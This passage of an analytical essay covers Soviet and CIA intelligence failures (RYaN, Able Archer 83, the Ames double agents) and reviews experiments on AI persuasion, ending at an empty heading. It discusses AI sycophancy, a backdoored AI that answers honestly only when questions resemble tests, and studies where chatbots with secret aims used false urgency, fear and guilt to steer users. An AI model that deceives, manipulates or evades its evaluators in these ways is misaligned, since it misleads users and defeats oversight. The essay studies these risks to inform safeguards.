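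The Stasi also proposed new indicators, some of which pointed to war whatever Western intelligence services did. The signs included more spying, less work by the services' officers abroad, and an effort to keep to the usual routine when other events made an increase likely. These cannot all be evidence of an attack, because if one is more likely when an attack is coming, at least one of the others must be less likely.

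In August 1984 a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, warned East German colleagues against being deceived by the number of indicators. He wanted to keep only indicators of preparations that an attacker could not do without. The KGB had also decided to give field officers general assignments instead of the full list, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language", according to Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

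### How the reports fed the fear

RYaN started from a fixed hypothesis. The heading of Moscow's telegram to London described the task as an assignment "to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear missile attack on the USSR". Officers could comply by finding preparations, but they had no instruction to look for evidence that there were none.

Headquarters in Moscow then praised the officers who found something. When a local campaign for blood donors matched one of Moscow's requirements, the London station reported it, and in March 1984 Moscow singled out the report as especially interesting. Moscow also called Czechoslovak reports on the American civil defence agency "priceless".

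Gordievsky said officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. According to the Board, none of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYaN thought an attack was close. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, and suspected that their own alarmist reports were partly to blame. The station still went on sending whatever "evidence" it could find.

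Moscow required a report every two weeks even when there was nothing new, which could have given it a record of quiet weeks, but the KGB's London station often failed to send one.

The reports also lost context on their way to Moscow. In March 1984 officers at the station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, and reported it to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. KGB field reports did not normally name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken public news for secret intelligence.

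Headquarters then sent its own alarming interpretations back to London. When it learned of a NATO document that called for better communications in a crisis, it told the station that this was another significant sign of preparations for a sudden attack. The Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", and Gordievsky called it a "vicious circle".

The officers gave headquarters the answers it wanted, which in an AI would count as sycophancy. Nobody had to plant false information, though an enemy who wanted to deceive Moscow could have used the same channels.

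### Twenty weak reports and one alarming claim

A calculation shows how slow distortion can work. The numbers are invented, and there is no sign that the KGB reasoned this way.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy is planning an attack. The odds are 1 to 99. To take account of a new report, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the report would be if an attack were planned than if it were not:

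new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an attack is planned, and each report is 1.2 times as likely to appear if one is planned as if none is. One report raises the analyst's estimate only to 1.2 per cent. But if the analyst receives twenty and treats them as independent, the odds are multiplied by 1.2 twenty times, or by about 38. They rise from 1 to 99 to about 38 to 99, a probability of about 28 per cent.

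This slow distortion makes fast persuasion much easier. If the analyst then receives a more alarming claim, one that is ten times more likely to appear when an attack is planned than when it is not, the analyst's belief rises from 28 to about 79 per cent. The same claim would bring an analyst who had stayed at 1 per cent to only 9 per cent. In the earlier example, the leader strikes once the chance of an enemy attack passes 60 per cent, and only the analyst who had read the twenty reports would put the danger above that threshold.

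Two corrections would undo most of the damage.

| What the analyst receives | Odds multiplied by | Belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent reports | 38 | 28% |
| The same twenty, then the alarming claim | 383 | 79% |
| The alarming claim alone | 10 | 9% |
| Twenty reports that repeat one news story | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Twenty signs found and twenty not found | 0.44 | 0.4% |

Twenty reports that copy one news story contain no more information than the story itself, so the analyst should multiply by 1.2 only once.

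The last row includes the signs that officers looked for and did not find. Suppose a sign turns up in 60 per cent of checks if an attack is planned and in 50 per cent if it is not. The ratio for finding it is 60/50, or 1.2, and the ratio for not finding it is 40/50, or 0.8. If forty checks produce twenty signs, which is the number expected when no attack is planned, the estimated probability of an attack should fall below 1 per cent. If the station reports only the twenty signs it found, the estimate rises to 28 per cent.

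### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year they tested new procedures and simulated moving their forces through every stage of alert. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. No such alert existed. The telegram implied that one possible explanation for the alert was that the countdown to a first strike had begun.

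The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. The Soviet bloc flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. Commanders stopped other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. But American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war.

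Miles thinks the story of a near-war is wrong. Using East German, Czechoslovak and other Soviet-bloc sources, he argues that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had not yet been made. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, and a Stasi spy inside NATO reported no preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear use, whereas a military expecting a real attack would probably have stayed on alert. At its next meeting, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters.

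Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was too ill to attend meetings, so he might have discussed the danger at his bedside. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that the Politburo had met without him in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) also concludes that RYaN was not operational and that there was no nuclear crisis.

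Miles has the better evidence about the top leadership, although many Russian files remain closed. His description of RYaN as a research project fits the planned computer system better than it fits the London station, which had been under orders to report since February. RYaN was probably both a research project and a working reporting system, with stations sending in signs before Moscow had a settled way to weigh them. The best-documented distortions, the reports on blood donors and Greenham Common, came to light in March 1984, four months after the exercise. RYaN is therefore good evidence of how an intelligence service can mislead itself, but it does little to show that this nearly started a war.

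The Board thought American analysts had made a similar mistake. In two 1984 estimates, the analysts said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board accused them of explaining away facts that did not fit. Miles thinks the analysts' conclusion was right, but they could still have been too sure of it.

For questions this important, the Board wanted estimates to set out each main interpretation, with its rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. During the exercise, Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

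### What an AI could do in such a system

RYaN's planners wanted computers to analyse all the signs together. In 1986 the Stasi was still planning to study how computers could help. Current AI models could do most of the routine work. They could read the news in dozens of languages, count the cars in photographs of a car park, match each item to an indicator, write the cable and update the total.

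An AI given the KGB's instructions would probably make the bias worse. It could send thousands of reports, far more than the officers at a station could. In the calculation above, 28 weak reports, none making an alarming claim, raise a belief from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent, and 50 raise it to about 99 per cent. If developers rewarded the system for finding matches, or trained it on headquarters' approval, they would recreate the incentives of the London station. An AI-written summary might also omit that a report came from a newspaper.

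The same software could do the checking that the KGB neglected. It could trace twenty reports back to one BBC broadcast, check how many blood drives Britain holds in a normal March, and count the warning signs that did not appear. It could also argue for the most ordinary explanation, such as that NATO was holding its annual exercise. The officers in London had careers to protect and mostly kept their doubts within the station, but the software could attach reasons for doubt to every report.

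No AI could measure the likelihood ratios properly, though, because there has never been a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. Data can show how often a sign appears in peacetime, but not how often it appears before such an attack. The figure of 1.2 would still be a guess, however precisely the software reported it. An agency could at least check for the KGB's kind of bias by giving the system a month of ordinary news and seeing whether its estimate of the danger goes down.

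## CIA reports from Soviet-controlled agents

From 1986, the KGB deliberately passed a mixture of true and false information to the CIA through people the CIA was treating as its own spies. CIA officers knew or suspected that Moscow controlled some of these people, but still sent a number of the reports to senior officials, including presidents, without warning them that the sources might be controlled.

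The deception depended on Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt who began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985 and continued until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. In 1985 he betrayed ten of the CIA's agents, foreigners who spied for it inside the Soviet government. Risen reports in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* that at least nine of them died as a result.

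### How Moscow took over the reporting

Once the KGB knew who the CIA's agents were, it could force some of them to keep reporting under its orders. It could also send new people to offer to spy for the CIA. Time's *The CIA* put the number of these double agents at half a dozen or more. They handed over real secrets, called "feed", so that the CIA would trust them when they later supplied something false. The CIA had long done the same to the KGB, and some KGB officers had won promotions with the secrets the CIA's double agents gave them.

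By December 1985 six CIA agents had vanished, and the agency's investigators considered whether a traitor, careless methods or compromised communications had caused the losses. In 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer posing as a traitor, sold the agency documents that helped to protect Ames by attributing the arrests to skilful Soviet surveillance and luck. He also promised to name the false volunteers the KGB was about to send if the CIA would treat them as genuine, saying that the KGB would otherwise realise that someone had talked.

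Ames also told Moscow how the CIA checked whether an agent was genuine, and gave it finished intelligence reports and papers on arms control. The KGB could therefore prepare its agents for the checks and see what Washington already believed. Nobody has shown publicly how closely the KGB tailored its false reports to this information.

### Ninety-five reports without a warning

On 31 October 1995, CIA director John Deutch made the main findings public in his *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995). He said the most troubling discovery was that readers had not known that some of the most sensitive reports they received came from sources under known or suspected KGB control.

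CIA rules allowed officers to pass on such material if they clearly described the source as doubtful. The damage assessment team reviewed about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 and found 95 that broke this rule. The CIA had believed that Moscow controlled the agent behind 35 of them and had some suspicion about the other 60. Many of the 35 dealt with weapons technology and arms control.

Officials gave different figures for how many reports reached a president. Deutch said in December 1995 that at least three of the 95 did. A month earlier, Arlen Specter, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said that eleven of the 35 went to presidents, and that Bill Clinton received at least one before his inauguration. The two figures are compatible, because Deutch gave only a minimum. The total of 95 may be too low, because the team had not examined every report from a suspect source.

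Deutch concluded that Moscow was trying to convince Washington that it was still a superpower with strong military research. The reports may have exaggerated Moscow's work on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft. The questionable material also included documents on a new capability of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile.

These subjects matter for nuclear decisions, but the direction of their effect is hard to predict. In the threshold model, an American president who overestimates Soviet forces may see a reason to wait, because a first strike would destroy too few of them, but also a reason to strike, because being hit first would be worse. The Soviet government probably hoped to look too strong to attack, but it could not control which conclusion a frightened president would draw.

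### Why officers kept sending them

The damage assessment singled out the chief of reports in the CIA's Soviet division for criticism. He and other mid-level officers apparently thought the information was genuine and feared that a warning would distract readers from its value. Time describes an officer who sent out 16 reports without a warning, arguing that the information was still accurate and useful. Specter said the officers thought they had screened out the disinformation.

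This position had some logic, since a double agent can pass on true secrets, and an agency that threw them all away would lose real intelligence. But the officers could not reliably tell which information was false, because the agents who might have contradicted it were in prison or dead. Deutch said that losing genuine sources made it harder for Washington to see how far Soviet military technology had declined.

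The officers also had reasons to want the reports to be good. Defense Department staff who developed and bought weapons kept asking for raw Soviet military intelligence. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, argues that the Soviet division still needed sources and had to produce reports. The writer Thomas Powers suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *The CIA* that the agency wanted to hide how many spies it had lost. Deutch's reforms are some evidence for the institutional explanation, since he changed a system that had rewarded officers for the number of agents they recruited. After the division removed its chief of reports, his successors kept omitting the warnings.

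Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) notes that doubts about the Soviet army's performance in Afghanistan were unwelcome in the 1980s, when the United States was increasing defence spending. In that setting, readers of the CIA's reports needed less proof to believe that the Soviets had an advanced fighter than that Soviet factories were falling behind.

### How the warnings disappeared

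Inside the CIA, a reports officer was often the first to see the raw intelligence and so wrote the description of the source that analysts had to rely on. If the officer left out a suspicion that the Soviets controlled the source, an analyst could study the report for weeks without learning of it.

Officers also prepared different versions of reports for different readers and left the warnings out of some. According to Specter, some reports to other agencies indicated that the source was questionable, but the presidents received no such indication. In 1988 CIA officials argued over whether a set of Soviet military documents from suspected double agents was authentic. The CIA then sent the documents to the Pentagon without mentioning the argument.

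Sometimes the reader's own staff removed the CIA's warning about a source. In 1993 the CIA sent the Pentagon a report on Russian anti-aircraft weapons that clearly stated its doubts about the source. Time reported that Air Force officials found the report useful in defending their $73 billion F-22 fighter programme. They cut the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, who was then a senior Pentagon official. He was misled even though the CIA had followed its rule.

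The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) records a finding by the CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, that the directorate that ran the agents either failed to inform its readers about the sources or misinformed them, although the CIA had suspected tainted sources since 1986. *Time* dates the CIA's discovery of the deception to 1991, which may be when suspicion became firm knowledge. Some CIA officials disputed the charge that they had hidden the sources, and said they had identified them properly.

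According to The Michigan Daily's *CIA report* (1995), Hitz wanted twelve people to answer for the failure, including former directors William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey. The three replied that their subordinates had never told them the reports were tainted. If so, the people who vouched for the reports to the White House were as badly informed as the presidents who read them. Deutch did not discipline the three former directors. He reprimanded the only one of the twelve still at the agency and said he would have dismissed two others.

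He also set up a review, run by the National Intelligence Council, to tell customers more about sensitive sources without exposing operations. He wanted analysts and counterintelligence officers, who look for enemy spies and deception, to help check agents from the start. These measures did not solve the general problem. *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures* (Jehl, 2004) reported that American officials who weighed claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war generally did not know that much of the information came from defectors linked to exile groups that wanted an American invasion. A false AI report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 involved a similar loss of information about sources.

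### The dispute over weapons and treaties

Specter said the tainted reports might have led the Pentagon to waste billions of dollars on weapons. Intelligence officials answered that the Pentagon would never develop or buy a weapon solely because of what a Russian spy had told it. Deutch took a position between them. The damage team had found that the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin".

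The F-22 became the main example, but it is a poor one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies* points out that the Pentagon began developing it before Ames started spying. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in the late 1980s, said he had relied more on military intelligence than on the CIA and had been under pressure to cut spending. The false reports may still have helped the Air Force defend the programme later, as the 1993 summary suggests. Specter later quoted a defence official's much smaller estimate of about $200 million for purchases the Pentagon had speeded up.

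Preliminary studies by the State and Defense Departments concluded that the reports had played no significant role in any policy, doctrine or budget decision. Both departments were judging their own decisions and had little to gain from admitting that the KGB had fooled them. A Pentagon review panel also used a narrow test. It looked for a policy or purchase that tainted intelligence had shaped "in and of itself", and found none.

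Such a test would rarely detect slow distortion. If five sources each make a Soviet radar look slightly better, an investigator can discount any one of them and conclude that the Pentagon would still have bought the same aircraft. Deutch allowed for this when he told Congress that the tainted reporting had "a substantial role" in shaping the debate, though he denied that it had decided policy.

He was firmer about arms control. Ames had given Moscow American intelligence reports prepared for the negotiations on conventional forces in Europe and on START, the treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons. The damage team found no major case in which the Soviets had manoeuvred American or NATO negotiators into giving up a weapon or accepting inspection terms they would otherwise have refused. Negotiators could check many Soviet claims using satellites and their own technical experts. The available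 evidence therefore suggests that the deception was real but had a modest effect, though investigators had only part of the record.

### Why a good record did not help

Intelligence officers naturally trust a source who has often been right, and a calculation with invented numbers shows when that trust is misplaced. Suppose an analyst can check twenty of a source's reports against satellite photographs, and all twenty are correct.

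| Kind of source | Chance that a checkable report is correct | Chance that all twenty are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent who sometimes makes mistakes | 95% | 36% |
| Swindler who guesses | 50% | About one in a million |
| Controlled agent who lies only when nobody can check | 100% | 100% |

The perfect record practically rules out the swindler, but it is almost three times as likely to come from the controlled agent as from the honest one. An analyst who first saw a 10 per cent chance that Moscow controlled the agent, and otherwise thought the agent honest, should raise that to about 24 per cent. A careful controller would add a few harmless mistakes to match the honest agent's record, and then the twenty reports would not help the analyst tell the two apart.

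An agent's track record covers only the kinds of report that someone has been able to check. An agent who correctly names a hundred Soviet officers has shown access to personnel files. That gives little assurance that the agent is right about the range of a secret missile, especially if Moscow gains from a false answer and nobody can test it for years. The same reasoning applies to a human expert, a commercial database or an AI whose inner workings the reader cannot inspect.

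### Questioning an AI instead of a spy

An AI should be easier to check than a secret agent in some ways. A CIA officer in Moscow might have only a few minutes with an agent, and could not repeat the meeting to see whether the agent's answer changed. Testers can ask an AI the same question thousands of times, erase its memory after each conversation, and vary one detail at a time.

For example, testers could ask an AI to estimate the range of a Russian radar from a fixed set of documents. Half the requests would come from an office that wants a new fighter, and half from an office that wants to cancel it. The estimate should be the same for both. If it differs, the testers have found a slant, even if they don't know the true range. This test is well suited to catching sycophancy.

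It would miss an AI that overstated the radar's range to everyone, as the KGB's agents might have done. To catch that, testers need questions with known answers or separate evidence. Putting the question to more copies of the same model does not provide separate evidence, because the copies share any slant the model has. Another company's model would be a better check, unless it had learned from the same false documents.

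Rare falsehoods are even harder to find. If an AI gave a slanted answer to one question in a thousand, chosen at random, a test of 3,000 questions would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But the chance could be zero if the slant appeared only when American forces were on high alert and none of the questions mentioned an alert. Someone who had tampered with the system and knew the tests, as the KGB knew the CIA's tests, could make it give unslanted answers whenever a question resembled a test question. Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model, as they cannot with a spy, but they can interpret only part of what they find.

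Rerunning an AI would be especially useful after someone discovered a deception. Deutch's team spent a year and a half on the damage from Ames and still could not say exactly what the false reports had changed. An agency that had kept the same version of an AI, with every question and document it had received, could repeat old requests without the corrupted material and compare the answers. It could then trace which estimates had used the original answers. If the supplier had since replaced the model, or officials had consulted it in unsaved private chats, investigators would again have to interview people about what they remembered reading.

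## Experiments on how far AI can change people's minds

Researchers can use experiments to measure how far AI changes people's opinions, whereas nobody can measure how far Llewellyn Thompson changed Kennedy's mind or how much the KGB's false reports changed American estimates. They ask volunteers for an opinion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, let them exchange typed messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then ask again. A control group chats about something unrelated or reads some information without a chatbot. The difference between the groups, in points on that scale, is the effect of the AI.

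### Conspiracy theories and elections

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average. Someone who started at 80 out of 100 would typically have ended near 64. The study tested an influential view in psychology that evidence could do little against conspiracy theories, because believing in them meets a psychological need. Each of the 2,190 believers who took part described a theory and the evidence that seemed to support it, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, answered those points with counter-evidence. The effect was still there two months later, and participants also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that they had not discussed.

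The AI in that experiment was arguing for the truth. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of its claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. So AI could shift stubborn beliefs with good evidence, but the experiment could not show whether bad evidence would work as well.

Hause Lin and colleagues applied the method to election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points, about a third of which remained after a month. For comparison, political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. People who had opposed the candidate shifted more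 than those who already agreed. The effect was more than 10 points in conversations about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

### AI against human persuaders

A leader's AI would be competing with experienced human advisers, who are harder to outdo than an advertisement, so it matters whether AI can persuade people better than other people can.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions, some about future events. Participants took the quiz alone or while chatting with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The persuader had to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong on about half the questions. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

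People working alone answered 70 per cent of questions correctly. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78 per cent with a human and 82 per cent with Claude. When the persuader argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 62 per cent with a human and 55 per cent with Claude. Claude was therefore better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading people, although most people still resisted the wrong answers.

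Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and they probably concluded that it was unreliable. Afterwards they followed its advice 61 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. Quiz takers who resisted a human persuader in the same way kept following that person's advice about as often as before.

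*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier experiments and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The results depended heavily on the model, the topic and whether there was a real conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence from a larger experiment with newer models. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy. Several members of the research team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The team also hired professional canvassers and held a tournament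 to find the most persuasive members of the public.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but did not reliably improve their results. None of the 275 people tested in the main comparison did better than the AI's average.

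The AI also persuaded people to donate money. The researchers gave volunteers a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking with the AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

### What made the AI more persuasive

The most detailed evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person.

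| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 points |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Training for persuasion, in models that anyone can download | 2.3 points |
| Training for persuasion, in companies' own models | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
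| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

The training method that worked used a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The team trained this model on about 56,000 earlier conversations. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A government would therefore not need to own a leading AI laboratory to have a persuasive AI.

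Personalisation increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. The models received people's opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also facts such as age and party, but the gain never exceeded one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These experiments cannot show what difference it would make if an AI had much richer material, such as years of a president's private conversations.

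The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation would shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who disagreed at the start.

Most of these gains seem to come from the number of factual claims the AI makes. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Instructing the AI to provide information worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values.

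In the debating experiment, the researchers tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. Normally it wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When they limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 claims, its effect dropped by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced its effect by 7.5 points, so extra claims probably bring diminishing returns.

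The number of claims an AI makes explains its persuasiveness better than a confident style does, at least for arguments about policy. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude's confident style explained part of its success, because it used more words such as "completely". But in the debating experiment, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did and still won.

### Persuasion and accuracy

About 81 per cent of the AI's claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

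| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 percentage points |
| Instructions to give facts, in the newer GPT-4o | Up | 62% accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| Picking replies with a second model | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 percentage points |
| Training on earlier successful conversations | No clear change | Up 4.9 percentage points |
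| Instructions to make things up | No clear change | Down 2.5 percentage points |

The last row suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. A model pushed to produce many facts probably gets more of them wrong, and people respond to how many claims it makes. In the most persuasive combination, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

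In the debating experiment, listeners rarely noticed false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no connection with how many of the partner's claims were wrong, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Checking each claim would not remove the danger either. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument can mislead by leaving things out even if every claim in it is accurate. An AI could give a president ten true signs that an enemy was mobilising and omit the annual exercise that explained them all.

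### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In most of these experiments the chatbot argued openly, but Google DeepMind tested chatbots that hid their aims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In the financial version, people thought they were testing an AI investment service, but the model, Gemini 3 Pro, had secret instructions to steer them towards either a safe or a risky fund. The other versions dealt with public policy and health supplements.

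One group talked to a model that had a secret aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. A second group talked to a model that had the same aim but instructions not to deceive. The control group read cards that favoured one option.

On public policy, the model with manipulative instructions used manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of its replies, compared with 9 per cent for the other model. Both models changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two models. On finance, both were better than the cards at reversing people's preferences and getting them to invest a bonus. The manipulative instructions helped only in strengthening preferences people already had. The results for health were mixed, and the model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference.

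Counting threats and guilt trips in an AI's replies would therefore give a developer a poor measure of its influence. In the threshold model, false urgency can tip a leader towards striking. The experiments tested false urgency along with other tactics but did not isolate its effect.

Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A finding about British volunteers may not apply well to officials in Delhi, let alone Moscow or Beijing.

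### Writing assistants

People may not expect software that finishes their sentences to try to persuade them, as they would a debater. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied this kind of software in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported a similar, earlier experiment, and Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes the new experiments in detail.

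In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some saw AI suggestions of about 24 words, all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Afterwards, their opinions on a five-point scale were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone. That is a little over a tenth of the scale's range, about the same shift as an open argument with a chatbot produced in the British experiments. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

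In the second, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about one of four subjects, including the death penalty and fracking. Only those with the biased assistant moved towards its position. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

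*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the AI assistant had already chosen which ideas they would see. An analyst using such an assistant could agree with every sentence of a draft and still end up with a one-sided paper.

Writing assistants also change what readers think of the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI, and showed the paragraphs to 11,091 readers. The writers came across as more competent and more opinionated when they used AI. Other readers trusted AI-assisted writers more. The writers objected to many of the ways AI distorted how they came across, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

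An intelligence officer who is unsure whether a missile brigade has moved might therefore approve a draft that sounds more certain than the officer is, and the president's staff might trust it more for that reason. Nobody has tested this with intelligence reports, but it could slowly distort them without anyone intending to mislead.

### Warnings

A warning is easy to give and seems to help in ordinary conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half, a reduction of about 2 points. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference, and the warning did not significantly reduce their trust in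 AI generally.

In the experiment with the writing assistant, Williams-Ceci's team told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their views. Perhaps people can discount an opponent's argument more easily than one they have just put into their own words. The experiments used different models and warnings, though, so this explanation is only a guess.

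Even when warnings reduce influence, a good deal of it remains. The American voters in Lin's experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The quiz takers knew their partner's advice might be unhelpful, but many still followed it to the wrong answer.

These results give governments reason to protect the drafting stage. Shanahan wants finished assessments to carry a label disclosing the use of AI. Such a label might make a president more careful, but it would come too late for the analyst who wrote the assessment with a biased assistant. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. Analysts could do the same and keep the first version so that a colleague could see what changed.

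### From volunteers to leaders

These experiments tested persuasion on members of the public, mostly paid volunteers from online survey sites, who had little to lose by changing their minds. None tested it on serving officials, military officers or intelligence analysts. The experts who took part did the persuading.

In the threshold model, a leader who puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent and would strike at 60 per cent is only 10 points from striking. The AI in the debating experiment shifted people's opinions by about 13 points. But those opinions were about British policy rather than an enemy's intentions, and the volunteers did not have to act on them. The comparison shows only that shifts large enough to matter are possible in some settings.

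The average change also tells us little about how far any one person moved. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Some would have crossed the middle of the scale anyway, because people's answers vary from one survey to the next, but the AI clearly persuaded a larger share of opponents to switch sides than the humans did.

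Changing a belief may not change what a person does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found, in a study of 14,779 people, that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give to charity. But they found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. An AI might convince a president that an attack was likely without making the president more likely to order a strike, or might push a president towards ordering a strike without much changing how likely they thought an attack was.

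#### What would protect a leader

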